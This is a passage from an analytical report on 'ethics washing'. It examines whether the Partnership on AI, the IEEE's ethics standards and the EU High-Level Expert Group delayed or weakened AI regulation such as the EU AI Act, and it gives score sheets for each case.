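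Company influence at the top has declined a little. Horvitz chaired the board in 2020, and Jerremy Holland, a research director at Apple, chaired it until 2026. According to the Partnership on AI, his successor, Jatin Aythora, is from the BBC, and one vice-chair is from the bank Capital One and the other from the non-profit sector.

The clearest complaint about power came from Access Now, an international digital rights organisation. When it joined in 2019, it said that ethical principles could "only be a first step" and that binding safeguards had to follow. It left in October 2020, writing in its resignation letter that "there is an increasingly smaller role for civil society to play within PAI" and that it "did not find that PAI influenced or changed the attitude of member companies". It also wanted a ban on facial recognition and other biometric technology that enables mass surveillance,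 and saw no chance that the Partnership would support one.

Terah Lyons, the Partnership's executive director, told VentureBeat that changing an industry takes time and that the Partnership had been running programmes for only two years. She said some companies had already changed their choices as a result of those programmes. Her examples included Facebook and Microsoft taking part in a contest to detect deepfakes, but she declined to name the companies that had changed their approach to fairness. On facial recognition, she said the Partnership decided case by case where it could have the most effect.

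Her second answer is hard to check without names. In her third, she does not explain why the Partnership could have more effect on prison software than on a technology its own members sold.

Access Now did not accuse the Partnership of stopping a law. It said governments were increasingly willing to ban facial recognition, and gave this as a reason to spend its time elsewhere. Membership did not stop the ACLU, Amnesty International or the Electronic Frontier Foundation from leading or supporting such bans. The campaigners probably lost time, as privacy advocates did in the Do Not Track group.

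Amnesty, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Human Rights Watch are missing from the list of about 140 partners in the 2025 annual report. The ACLU, Article 19 and the AI Now Institute are still on it, along with OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and Google. Anthropic is not listed, so the Partnership doesn't represent all the leading developers. Five more partners joined in April 2026.

### What it published, and who cited it

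The Partnership has never written a code that companies must follow. Members agree to "endeavor to uphold" its general tenets, and most of its work consists of voluntary guidance. The main items are:

- a 2019 report on risk assessment in criminal justice and, in 2020, a paper against using PATTERN, a scoring tool that American federal prisons were using to choose prisoners for early release
- ABOUT ML, which tells developers how to document machine learning systems
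- the AI Incident Database, launched in 2020, which now holds more than 1,000 reports of AI failures
- a 2023 framework for synthetic media, such as AI-generated video, with ten founding supporters
- 2023 guidance on releasing foundation models, the large general models on which developers build other products

The 2019 report went well beyond what companies usually volunteer. It called for regular audits by an independent body that would include public defenders, judges, civil rights groups and people who had been in prison, and for outside researchers to have access to the data and models.

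Officials have cited this work mostly in non-binding documents. The timeline in the Partnership on AI's *Progress Through Partnership* lists the White House's AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding 2022 statement that cites ABOUT ML, and 2024 citations by the standards agency NIST, the State and Labor Departments and two other agencies. The AI Bill of Rights called for more protection for the public, so it is hard to read that citation as an argument for less law. The Partnership also contributed to drafting the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which helps companies comply with a law already in force.

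No official is known to have given the Partnership's work as a reason for dropping or delaying a rule. This is only modest evidence that the work had no such effect, because an organisation celebrating its tenth anniversary would list a government agency's praise and leave out a lobbyist who used its framework to argue against a bill. The Partnership says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that it is not a lobbying organisation but wants to be "a resource to policymakers". That does not settle the matter, because the statement to the Judicial Council shows that being such a resource can include trying to change a rule. The Partnership also urged governments to create special visas for AI researchers, which would help its corporate members to recruit.

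A year after the Partnership on AI published its synthetic media framework, the EU adopted the AI Act, which requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial. If the framework's voluntary labelling had persuaded lawmakers that they needed no rule, one would expect them to have left the subject alone.

### Twenty-four companies and their promises

If ethics work was a way of avoiding law, we would expect companies that signed up to principles to have opposed regulation. De Laat (2021), in *Companies Committed to Responsible AI*, found 24 companies with substantial AI expertise that had committed to principles. Nineteen had published their own, and the other five counted only because they belonged to the Partnership. He then searched the web for what each company had put into practice and for its views on regulation.

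| What de Laat found | Companies (of 24) |
|---|---|
| Published no concrete steps on internal governance | 14 |
| Only made their teams more diverse | 2 |
| Set up an ethics committee or review board | 8 |
| Published neither training materials nor software tools | 12 |
| Produced both training materials and software tools | 5 |
| Made a public statement about government regulation | 10 |

Google, Microsoft and IBM were far ahead of the rest. They published free software for measuring whether a model treats groups differently, explaining its predictions or protecting the data it learned from. De Laat concluded that the charge of mere ethics washing did not fit these three. But he relied on what companies chose to publish, so he could see which committees existed but not whether they ever stopped a product. He acknowledged that limit and mentioned Google's dismissal of the AI ethics researcher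 Timnit Gebru in December 2020 as a reason for doubt.

He also answered the charge of pre-emption. Corporate principles began to appear in large numbers early in 2018, and by the middle of that year Microsoft was asking for a law on facial recognition. Others followed, so he thought AI regulation did not seem to have been softened or delayed. This is a useful reply to the claim that companies simply talked lawmakers out of acting, but it infers what happened to the law from what companies said about it. He was also writing when the Commission had only just proposed the AI Act, so nobody could yet compare the first draft with a final text.

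He also describes ten companies as endorsing government regulation, but his own table lists SAP as seeing no need for new AI legislation. SAP had proposed a global code of conduct as an "alternative to AI-specific regulation", a plain statement of pre-emptive intent. Of the other nine, Intel and Facebook mainly wanted rules on privacy or online content, and the consultancy McKinsey mostly advised companies to engage with regulators. That leaves only about six asking for rules on AI itself, and most of those wanted the rules limited to risky uses.

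### When companies ask for a light law

A company may ask for a mild law to prevent a strict one, so under Ochigame's third premise, asking for regulation does not refute the charge that the company wants none.

Suppose a scale for rules on police facial recognition runs from 0 (no rules) to 100 (a ban), and a company asks for and gets 40, meaning bias tests and public notices. By the Schneider and Baltz formula, the company's influence score is 40 if the legislature had planned no rules and 60 if it was about to pass a ban. Both scores are high, but the law is stricter than the legislature planned in the first case and weaker in the second, so only the second is pre-emption.

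Washington State shows how hard it can be to tell the two cases apart. In December 2018 Microsoft set out requirements for a facial recognition law, including independent testing, human review of important decisions and limits on surveillance. In March 2020 the state passed a law with similar requirements, written by Senator Joe Nguyen, who was also a Microsoft employee. De Laat calls this an apparent case of regulatory capture, and Microsoft had tried to rule out a ban. The ACLU wanted a halt to the technology until strict conditions were met. Microsoft helped to weaken the law if that halt had a majority, but otherwise the state gained rules it would have lacked. San Francisco's ban shows that such majorities existed in some city councils, which tend to be further to the left than state legislatures.

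In either case, Microsoft acted through its own blog, its lobbyists and an employee. It did not need the Partnership to take a position on facial recognition, and the Partnership had not taken one.

The industry's public position has since become more divided. *As AI CEOs clash over regulation, a new culture war is brewing* (Nolan, 2026) reports that by September 2026 technology leaders disagreed about who should regulate advanced AI. *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (Digital Journal, 2026) reports that OpenAI said the same month it was working with the other two companies on a self-regulatory body modelled on FINRA, which oversees American brokers. Siegel had proposed a similar body for social media firms in his 2018 exchange with Ito. When Ito worried that industry groups left out civil society, Siegel replied that FINRA "is not an industry group.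 It's just paid for by industry." The leading developers have also had the Frontier Model Forum since 2023, so lobbyists no longer need the Partnership for an industry text to cite.

### The score sheet for the Partnership

| Test | A general AI law | Pretrial risk tools in California | Facial recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prospect | Against: no known bill in 2016 | Partly: a state council had to address bias in the tools, but no ban was close | For: four cities passed bans in 2019 |
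| Control | Partly: equal board seats, slightly over half the money from companies | Partly: staff wrote the text, and Ito said members watered it down | Partly: founders sold the technology, and the Partnership took no position |
| Use | Unknown: agencies cited its work, but not as a reason for less law | Unknown: it sent a statement, with no known effect | Unknown: it published only neutral educational material |
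| Change | Against: the EU passed a binding law in 2024 | Against: voters rejected S.B. 10 before it took effect | Partly: some cities passed bans, Washington State a milder law |
| Alternatives | Unknown | Against: the referendum decided the outcome | Against: Microsoft lobbied directly |

Facial recognition is the only column in which a stricter law was clearly in prospect, so a critic should start there, with the position papers and testimony that companies submitted to the Washington legislature in 2019 and 2020. If a company cited membership of the Partnership as a reason to reject a ban, and a legislator repeated that argument, the entry for "use" would change.

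## Did the body's text enter the law? The IEEE's ethics standards

The IEEE, the engineers' professional association, has worked on ethics standards for AI and other systems since 2016. There is little sign that its text entered the AI Act, and no sign that its standards delayed or weakened any law. If any industry ethics body has shaped a law by getting its own text into it, the IEEE is a likely candidate, because technical standards have a more direct route into law than guidance like the Partnership on AI's. Legislators can refer to standards, and other standards committees can copy them.

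### Who writes an IEEE standard

In *The Role of Legal Frameworks in Shaping Ethical Artificial Intelligence Use*, Mirishli (2025) lists the IEEE's AI ethics initiative among "industry-led" efforts, next to the Partnership on AI. He mentions the argument that companies use self-regulation to pre-empt stricter rules, but gives no example involving the IEEE. His list also includes the AI Now Institute, a research group known for criticising the industry, so we can't infer much from the label.

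Companies join the Partnership as members, but the IEEE's members are individuals, and most of its money comes from publications, conferences and dues. Anyone interested may join a working group that drafts a standard. Volunteers need not be IEEE members and the IEEE does not pay them, according to the foreword and notices in ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), the international edition of the ethics standard IEEE 7000.

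Technology companies often pay for the time their engineers spend on IEEE standards. IEEE 7000 took five years and hundreds of online discussions, which favours organisations with staff to spare. Companies themselves can join and vote in some IEEE projects, but IEEE 7000 was not one of them. The published standard lists its writers and voters without their employers, so readers can't tell from it how many worked for companies.

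Sarah Spiekermann, a professor in Vienna who was the working group's vice-chair, described its history in *What to Expect From IEEE 7000* (Technology and Society, 2022). The group started from her textbook, and she wrote the first draft in 2017. The group then answered more than a thousand comments over three ballots. In the end 77 people voted and 93 per cent approved. Comparing the names shows that 18 of the 77 were also in the working group. An academic set the direction, though company employees may have won changes through the comments.

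### From principles to standards

The IEEE Global Initiative on Ethics of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems produced *Ethically Aligned Design*, a long set of recommendations for people who build or govern AI. It published drafts for comment in December 2016 and December 2017, and a final version, called the First Edition, in 2019. The final version has eight general principles, which are voluntary and include human rights, well-being, transparency and accountability.

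The 7000 series was meant to turn such principles into procedures. IEEE 7001 deals with transparency, 7003 with bias and 7010 with effects on human well-being. IEEE 7000 covers the design process as a whole. Its working group decided early on not to focus it mainly on AI, because that would have narrowed its purpose. The standard therefore applies to any system, which makes it less useful for writing detailed AI rules.

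### What a company does under IEEE 7000

Suppose a company is developing software that screens CVs. The details below are invented. They follow the standard's five processes and draw on *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2022).

1. **Describe the system and its setting.** The company works out who will use the software and whom it will affect, including applicants and recruiters, and whether the idea is feasible legally, socially and environmentally.
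2. **Collect and rank values.** Representatives of these groups answer three questions. What good or harm would the software do if many employers used it? What would it do to people's character in the long run? Which duties does it put at risk? The company sorts the answers into clusters, such as fairness and privacy. Its leaders then rank the clusters, considering whether stakeholders agree that the system is good for society and whether they themselves can accept responsibility for the ranking. They also check it against the law and existing ethical guidelines.
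3. **Write requirements.** Fairness might become "a career break of up to two years must not lower an applicant's score".
4. **Look for threats and choose controls.** Past hiring data may penalise career breaks, so engineers test pairs of CVs that differ only in the break.
5. **Keep records and share them.** A register links each value to its requirements, threats and controls, so that outsiders can see why the company made its choices.

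In the standard, "shall" marks what a company must do to conform. An auditor can check the records to see whether the company consulted people, ranked the values and followed them through, but would find it much harder to fail a company for choosing the wrong values. The IEEE states, in the text reprinted in Danish Standards' *Systems and software engineering* (2022), that the processes "do not prescribe what is ethical and what is unethical" and cannot guarantee an ethical system.

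The standard does not rule out any type of product, though a company's leaders may abandon a project because of what they learn. The AI Act, by contrast, bans some uses outright. Ochigame's complaint that fairness tools sideline the option of a ban therefore partly applies to the standard too.

An exercise described by Spiekermann and Winkler shows how much the result can vary. Students in Vienna analysed a system for tracking customers inside a fashion shop aimed at older people. One group, which had read a list of ethical principles, named privacy as the most important challenge. Another group, which had not seen the list but had visited the shop and talked to customers, concluded that the system's most important value was helpfulness, because customers would share their location to get quick service. Spiekermann and Winkler use the case to argue against starting from ready-made lists,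 but add that the later check against the law might move privacy back above helpfulness. The process therefore relies on privacy law to protect privacy when customers care more about something else, which makes the standard a poor substitute for such a law.

### How much of the AI Act the standards covered

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, made a first survey of about 140 AI standards documents in 2021 without access to the full IEEE texts. The IEEE then shared them, including unpublished drafts. In *AI Watch*, Soler Garrido, Tolan and colleagues (2023) compared eight IEEE documents with the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act.

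Two experts reviewed each document separately and then agreed on scores from 0 to 1 for the requirements it mainly addressed. Each score is roughly breadth times depth, so a standard that covered three-quarters of an article's content in three-quarters of the necessary detail would get about 0.56. The table shows the four documents from the 7000 series. A dash means the experts gave no score.

| Requirement in the proposed Act | 7000 (ethical design) | 7001 draft (transparency) | 7003 draft (bias) | 7010 (well-being) |
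|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 0.56 | – | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Data and data governance | 0.25 | – | 0.60 | – |
| Record-keeping | – | 0.75 | – | – |
| Transparency and information for users | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.25 | – |
| Human oversight | – | 0.38 | 0.19 | – |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | – | – | 0.12 | – |
| Quality management | – | – | – | 0.12 |

Soler Garrido and colleagues singled out IEEE 7000, 7001 and 7003 as highly valuable and encouraged European standards writers to use parts of them. They warned against relying on the scores alone, because bias matters to nearly every requirement, so a standard on bias will look weak when judged against each one separately.

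None of the four documents fully covered any of the Act's requirements. IEEE 7000 dealt mainly with the early stages of design, whereas the Act requires risk management throughout the system's use. IEEE 7000 is also currently neutral, and would have to give priority to health, safety and fundamental rights. The transparency draft scored only 0.22 on the Act's transparency article because it mostly covers explaining a system's behaviour, while the article also requires detailed instructions for use. The draft's highest levels required explanations that may not be achievable in practice. The bias draft lacked guidance on choosing measures of bias and on telling justified from unjustified bias. The well-being standard relied largely on surveys and statistics, which are better suited to measuring trends across a population than to assessing the risks of one product.

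The reviewers also looked at three sets of IEEE certification criteria. These addressed most of the Act's requirements, but in less depth, and many criteria went beyond those requirements.

### Why an IEEE standard gives no presumption of conformity

A company that follows an IEEE standard gets no presumption of conformity with the AI Act, because only harmonised standards give one and the IEEE is not one of the recognised European standards bodies that can write them. The IEEE itself warns in its notices that following its standards does not amount to complying with regulations.

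An IEEE text can still enter the law indirectly. The international standards organisations ISO and IEC have agreements with CEN and CENELEC that make ISO and IEC standards easier to adopt in Europe. ISO and IEC adopted IEEE 7000 in November 2022 through a fast-track procedure, and Denmark made it a national standard the same month. CEN and CENELEC would still have to adopt IEEE 7000 for the AI Act, and the Commission would have to list it.

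The text of the IEEE's ethics standards does not seem to have entered the law. JTC 21, the joint committee that drafts the Act's standards, may adopt other organisations' work, and its remit in iTeh Standards' *CEN/CLC/JTC 21* gives the ISO/IEC subcommittee on AI as an example. IEEE 7000 went through a different ISO/IEC subcommittee, for software and systems engineering. The Joint Research Centre's *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan* found that the international standards under consideration covered the Act only in part, and that the committee planned dedicated European standards for many of the gaps. The European Files describes the resulting work as "homegrown".

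JTC 21 is not known to have adopted an IEEE standard or copied text from one. Some IEEE wording may still have entered its drafts, because the committee drafts in private and experts can take part in both organisations. Timing also made adoption harder. The IEEE published the finished bias standard, which the reviewers had rated highly, in January 2025, 20 months after the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards.

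Critics would have had most reason to worry if IEEE 7000 had become the harmonised standard for risk management without changes, which did not happen. A company could then have ranked its own values, documented the ranking and claimed the presumption of conformity. The Act would have required less in practice with no change to its wording. Soler Garrido and colleagues saw this problem and asked for the Act's own priorities to be built into the standard. Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, go further and argue that no technical standard can certify respect for fundamental rights, because violations depend too much on context and a court has to decide.

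The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, two months before the IEEE approved IEEE 7000. *Ethically Aligned Design* came out early enough to have influenced the Act, but principles such as transparency and accountability appear in so many AI guidelines that finding them in the Act doesn't show that they came from the IEEE. The most distinctive features of the IEEE's standards are the graded levels of transparency and the ranking of values by company leaders, and the Act has neither.

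### Did anyone use the standards to argue against a law?

The IEEE is not known to have asked legislators to rely on its ethics standards instead of passing a law. In *Effective Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), its American arm, IEEE-USA, called for mandatory audits and for legislation to hold designers, developers and deployers of AI accountable for harm. It recommended "soft law", such as guidance and standards, where flexibility matters, and regulation where enforcement matters.

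IEEE-USA also wanted the government to review existing laws before making new rules for special cases, and to promote standards developed through a "market-driven" process. Companies that oppose regulation often say similar things, which could be a reason for scepticism, but IEEE-USA did not claim that standards made legislation unnecessary. It also made a fairly open attempt to shape the rules by citing its own guide to regulating AI, which is based on IEEE 1012, an older standard for checking systems and software.

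The statement gives only IEEE-USA's position. IEEE Europe's *AI, Data and Governance* says the organisation's work includes "supporting regulatory frameworks such as the EU AI Act", which could mean endorsing the Act or just helping people apply it.

Lobbying by individual members is harder to check. The IEEE requires anyone who presents information on its standards in a talk or seminar to make clear that the views are personal. An engineer who told a legislator that IEEE 7000 made a bill unnecessary would therefore not be speaking for the IEEE, and the remark might appear only in the employer's lobbying papers. No such paper is known, but nobody seems to have searched for one systematically.

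### Who uses the standards

IEEE 7000 has few known uses, and the people reporting them usually have a stake in the standard. Spiekermann and Winkler, its vice-chair and a member of its working group, describe trials with a Viennese telemedicine start-up, where students found 54 ways the platform could harm people's values and 63 ways it could promote them. They report that, across three case studies, the method detected ten times more potential harm than ordinary development does.

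Their account of the drawbacks is more convincing, because they had less reason to exaggerate them. The telemedicine managers were reluctant to change a business purpose they had already chosen. The technology chief of Yoma, a UNICEF platform, said the method would change 80 to 85 per cent of how one designs a system, though he would use it again. Companies may also have to drop suppliers who won't open their systems to inspection.

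More recently, the Austrian consultancy msg Plaut used the standard in workshops for an education provider that wanted business software with an AI assistant, according to IEEE Europe's *IEEE 7000 in practice*. The consultancy said this helped build trust with the works council. Bohr, Pautasso and Zimmermann (2025) were still writing about "early adoption" more than three years after the standard's approval. The total number of users is unknown, since companies can apply the standard without telling the IEEE.

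The IEEE also runs CertifAIEd, a programme that certifies professionals and AI products. By November 2024 it had 167 authorised assessors in 28 countries, according to the IEEE Standards Association (2024). The announcement did not include the number of products certified.

The same announcement presented a specification for grading the trustworthiness of AI systems, which the IEEE wrote with the German engineering association VDE and two French organisations, Positive AI and IRT SystemX. The partners designed it to follow the AI Act, and a German government-backed project, MISSION KI, used it in developing its own quality standards. The specification's six headings match six of the seven requirements that the Commission's expert group published in 2019. In this case the influence ran from EU policy to the IEEE.

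### The score sheet for the IEEE

The IEEE's ethics standards had little visible effect on AI law. They did not hold it back, and JTC 21 appears to have made little use of the IEEE work that the Commission's own researchers recommended.

| Test | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Prospect | For, from 2021 | The Commission had proposed the AI Act, though no general AI bill was close when the IEEE began in 2016 |
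| Control | Partly | Individuals vote and an academic wrote the first draft of IEEE 7000, but employers may pay for volunteers' time and the lists don't name them |
| Use | Against, on the known record | IEEE-USA asked for legislation, and no official is known to have cited the standards as a reason for less law |
| Change | Against | The EU passed a binding law, and no cut or delay in it is traceable to the IEEE |
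| Alternatives | Unknown | With no change to explain, there is nothing to compare |

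## Did ethics guidelines replace a law or lead to one? The EU expert group, 2018 to 2021

The seven requirements that the IEEE and its partners followed in their specification came from the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the European Commission from 2018 to 2020. About half its members worked for companies or their lobby associations. One of the other members, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, publicly accused industry of using ethics debates to delay regulation. Two years after the group published its guidelines, the Commission proposed the AI Act. Critics can cite the two-year gap as evidence of delay, though defenders can reply that the Commission did propose a law.

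### How the Commission chose the group

In early 2018 DG CNECT, the European Commission's department for digital policy, published a *Call for Applications for the Selection of Members*. It sought up to 30 members for an expert group that would write ethics guidelines for AI and recommend future policy. AlgorithmWatch, a German organisation that studies automated decisions and was at first a member of the group, reports that there were 500 applications. On 14 June the Commission appointed 52 people.

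In slides for a seminar at the European Parliament, Metzinger (2019) counted 23 members from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society. Only four were philosophers. Klöver and Fanta reported in *No red lines* that industry had 26 seats, or half, with lobby associations included. The chairman, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, sat on the supervisory board of the software company SAP, which also had an employee in the group and a lobby association representing it. The group had no academic expert on data protection.

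Civil society may have been weaker in the group than the count of ten suggests. *Answer given by Mr Breton on behalf of the European Commission* (Breton, 2022) put the final membership at 50, with 23 from industry and 17 from academia. Of the other ten, four came from public authorities. Breton, then a commissioner, was replying to a question from the European Parliament about the group's make-up, and said the Commission had needed companies of different types and sizes from different sectors.

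Companies did not run the group, though. DG CNECT picked the members, appointed the chair on their recommendation and could ignore their advice. Members received travel expenses but no pay, which suits people whose employers will cover their time. They had to work by consensus and, if that failed, vote by simple majority. Twenty-six of the 52 members could block a majority but not form one. A consensus rule also makes it easier to remove a disputed passage than to keep it.

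### How the red lines disappeared

Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that he and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, had the job of defining "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should never allow. They held workshops and drew up a list that included autonomous weapons, citizen scoring, automated identification by facial recognition and AI systems that hide what they are. Industry representatives then pushed to remove the term "red lines" from the whole document.

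Ursula Pachl of the consumer organisation BEUC gave a similar account. She said that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the technology lobby association DIGITALEUROPE, had made sure the term was removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment.

The term had disappeared before the public consultation began. Freshfields, a law firm that had taken part in the group's workshops, reported in *EU presents draft AI ethical guidelines* that a leaked early draft had listed uses that "should not happen on EU-territory". The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), published on 18 December, used the heading "Critical concerns raised by AI", with a note that members "did not reach agreement" on how serious the concerns were.

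The wording under that heading was already a compromise. Members wrote that scoring citizens endangers their freedom, but asked for transparency and, ideally, a way to opt out. They raised "fundamental ethical concerns" about autonomous weapons, then added that such weapons could reduce collateral damage. Their firmest demand was that people always know whether they are dealing with a machine.

The final Guidelines of 8 April 2019 kept these subjects as concerns. Klöver and Fanta found neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable" in the text. Under the Guidelines, developers should instead weigh tensions between principles and document the trade-offs. Metzinger objected that some situations have no ethically acceptable trade-off.

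There is good evidence that industry weakened the Guidelines. Two participants said so, and the leaked draft supports their account. But companies were not all on the same side, since Bergmann worked for a company.

### What Metzinger claimed, and who disagreed

In his slides, Metzinger defined ethics washing as cultivating ethical debates to delay, avoid or replace regulation. *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (Haggstrom, 2019) quotes his charge that industry does this "to buy time". Haggstrom had worked with Metzinger on text that the group did not use. Metzinger also told Klöver and Fanta that politicians sometimes use ethics as a substitute for regulation.

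In a newspaper article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he called the Guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague", but also the best text on the subject in the world. He thought only the next Commission could now realistically set red lines.

Part of his complaint concerned a passage in the December draft on long-term risks, such as artificial consciousness and AI that improves itself without supervision. Luciano Floridi, a philosopher, and Virginia Dignum, an AI ethicist, threatened to leave the group if the passage stayed, and the group cut it to little more than a footnote. Many researchers at the time considered such scenarios unrealistic, so this dispute does not help show whether companies were trying to prevent a law.

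Floridi agreed in 2019 that some people exploit ethics to delay or replace good legislation. But he considered the Guidelines a significant improvement, because a single public standard makes it harder for companies to pick whichever principles suit them. Floridi had a stake in the text, as the term "explicability" came from a framework he had co-written. Metzinger had a stake too, since he wanted 12.5 per cent of the planned investment to go to academic AI ethics.

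Outside the group, Molavi (2019) questioned its diversity and called for effective red lines.

### What the group recommended next

Members also had to advise on policy, including regulation. Pachl, the consumer advocate, and Bonefeld-Dahl, the lobbyist, shared responsibility for drafting the proposals. Klöver and Fanta write that the group suspended its discussion of laws in November 2018 because it feared the Guidelines would be late. They thought the pause benefited DIGITALEUROPE and its member companies.

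But the pause caused little delay. The original call had scheduled the final recommendations for summer 2019. In December 2018 the group was aiming for May, and the recommendations came out on 26 June.

The recommendations were also tougher than the Guidelines. Inside Privacy's *Two new developments from the EU High-Level Working Group on AI* counted 33 actions. The group asked policymakers to consider new regulation and a mandatory assessment for systems with a large effect on people's lives. ALLAI, which Dignum co-founded, lists highlights in its *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI* that include a ban on mass scoring of individuals, a risk-based approach to new regulation and a call to define red lines. Industry had removed the term "red lines" in the winter, and it was back by the summer, but the group left others to define it.

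Access Now, which also had a seat on the group, welcomed the ban and the call for red-line criteria in *European Union more big words on AI but where are the actions*. Its main criticism was that the group wanted AI in use everywhere as soon as possible, at the expense of precautions. Veale (2020) argued in *A Critical Take on the Policy Recommendations* that the group had failed to acknowledge the power of those who control the infrastructure AI depends on.

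The group's last major paper was a checklist for developers. Organisations tested an early version from June to December 2019, and the final one came out in July 2020, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019).

### From guidelines to a proposal

- **July 2019:** Ursula von der Leyen, the incoming Commission president, promised AI legislation in her first 100 days.
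- **1 December 2019:** She took office.
- **19 February 2020:** The Commission published a White Paper, a document for consultation, instead of a bill. It proposed that high-risk AI should pass checks before sale.
- **21 April 2021:** The Commission proposed the AI Act, 13 months after the 100 days had run out.

Metzinger and another member, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, criticised the White Paper in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background. They said the Commission had written it without direct input from the group, and that members had learned of it from the press. They concluded that the few ethicists had been "nothing but a fig leaf". They still considered the checks before sale the White Paper's strongest proposal.

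The European Commission describes the relationship differently. On its page about the group, it lists the White Paper among the initiatives that drew on the recommendations and says the seven requirements "are guiding the upcoming legislative steps in AI". Both accounts can be true, because officials could use the published papers without speaking to the people who wrote them.

### What became binding

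In December 2018 the group had ten requirements. To reach the final seven, it merged eight of the ten into four (robustness with safety, for example), kept accountability and transparency, and added societal and environmental well-being.

The Act's prohibitions are in Article 5. *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) treats Articles 6 to 24 as the rules for providers of high-risk systems, mainly the companies that develop them. Other high-risk rules come later, including the assessment before sale in Article 43. The table compares the seven requirements with the high-risk rules in the Commission's 2021 proposal. The articles listed have the same numbers in the final Act.

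| Requirement in the Guidelines | Articles on high-risk systems | What the Commission left out of those articles |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | 14: people must be able to oversee, override and stop the system | Most of "agency", such as helping people make informed choices |
| Technical robustness and safety | 9: risk management; 15: accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Little |
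| Privacy and data governance | 10: quality of data | Privacy, which EU data protection law already covered |
| Transparency | 11 to 13: documentation, logs, instructions for the system's user | An explanation for the person affected |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | 10: checking data for bias | Accessibility, and a say for the people affected |
| Societal and environmental well-being | None | All of it |
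| Accountability | 17: quality management; 43: assessment before sale | Redress for people harmed |

The more technical a requirement from the guidelines was, the more likely it was to be kept in the proposed law. An engineer can test accuracy and keep logs, but there is no agreed test for societal well-being. The Commission suggested that companies cover environmental sustainability, accessibility and the participation of affected people in voluntary codes of conduct. Negotiators later restored some of the missing items.

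The Act also has a narrower scope than the Guidelines, which address anyone who develops or uses AI. Its Articles 9 to 15 apply only to high-risk systems, such as CV-screening software, and not to a music service's song recommendations. Metzinger and Coeckelbergh had warned that such a division could become a "Trojan horse", letting a harmful product into Europe because no one had classed it as high-risk.

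Metzinger's red lines had mixed success. The Commission proposed to ban social scoring by public authorities. For facial recognition and similar technology, it proposed to ban only live identification by police in public spaces, with exceptions such as the search for a missing child. For covert AI systems, it proposed only a duty to tell people that they are dealing with a machine. Military systems fell outside the Act. The Commission also proposed to ban certain manipulative systems and those that exploit people's age or disability.

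Technology companies do not seem to be responsible for the remaining gaps. Police forces and interior ministries had more reason than Google or SAP to want the exceptions for live identification. Defence is largely a matter for national governments, which is enough to explain why the White Paper left out weapons, though Metzinger and Coeckelbergh wondered whether the arms industry had kept them out.

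### Did the group buy time or supply the law?

The order of events is the strongest evidence that the group gave the industry more time before a law. The Commission's 2018 strategy already promised an "ethical and legal framework" for AI. The Commission began with ethics, and the group then set aside its discussion of law to finish the ethics guidelines.

Putting guidelines first may have delayed the bill by up to 13 months. Parliament faced elections in May 2019, so even a bill proposed in late 2018 would almost certainly have had to wait for the next Parliament. But the Commission could have used 2018 and 2019 to consult the public and assess the costs of a law, work that it did mainly in 2020. Von der Leyen might then have had a bill ready in March 2020. The delay could have been shorter than 13 months, because the pandemic began just as the deadline passed and a new president could have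 wanted her own consultation in any case.

There is also little sign that anyone used the Guidelines to argue against a law. The members wrote in their December draft that the text was not a substitute for regulation and did not aim to deter it. This made it awkward for a lobbyist to cite, even if critics could call the statement a disclaimer. In its response to the White Paper, DIGITALEUROPE (2020) asked for narrowly targeted rules, doubted that checks before sale were the best solution and preferred "principle-based internal governance processes". The association was arguing for less law, but it mentioned the group only to support its definition of AI. The Commission kept the checks, though it let companies carry out most of them on their own high-risk systems.

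The evidence that the group supplied the law's content is more direct. In the memorandum published with the 2021 proposal, the Commission wrote that it had derived the requirements for high-risk systems from the Guidelines, which more than 350 organisations had tried out. In the White Paper, it reported learning from that trial that existing law in many sectors did not specifically cover transparency, traceability and human oversight. The Commission was using a voluntary text there to show where binding rules were missing, as the FTC did with its survey of privacy policies in 2000.

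Officials sometimes cite experts for show, as Love found with American agencies, and the Commission had an interest in presenting its own group as useful. Similar ideas were available elsewhere. Germany's Data Ethics Commission, a government panel, recommended in October 2019 that rules get stricter as risk increases and that the worst systems be illegal. An AI law would probably have included human oversight and bias checks even if the group had never met.

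It is harder to show that the group sped up the law. The trial with 350 organisations probably saved officials some work, but they still took 14 months to turn the White Paper into a proposal. The Commission published the White Paper before the group had finished its checklist, so it was not waiting for the group by then.

In an interview with Forschung & Lehre (2021), three months after the proposal, Metzinger called the basic European idea exactly right but still warned of ethics washing. His account of the drafting stands up well, but the threat of a law remained. Industry removed the red lines from the non-binding guidelines, and some of them later returned in a bill that included fines.

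### The score sheet for the expert group

| Test | The group delayed the law | The group weakened the law |
|---|---|---|
| Prospect | Partly: a "legal framework" was planned from 2018, but nobody promised a bill until July 2019 | For, from July 2019 |
| Control | Partly: industry held half the seats, but the Commission set the tasks and could ignore the results | Partly: the same, and members say industry removed the red lines |
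| Use | Partly: the group put off its talks on law to finish the Guidelines | Against: the Commission cited the Guidelines as a source of binding duties |
| Change | Partly: the bill came 13 months after the promised date | Against: the bill contained bans that the Guidelines lacked |
| Alternatives | Unknown: the pandemic and a new Commission could explain the wait | Partly: police and defence interests could explain the narrower bans |

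## Did lobbying change the text? The EU AI Act and its code of practice

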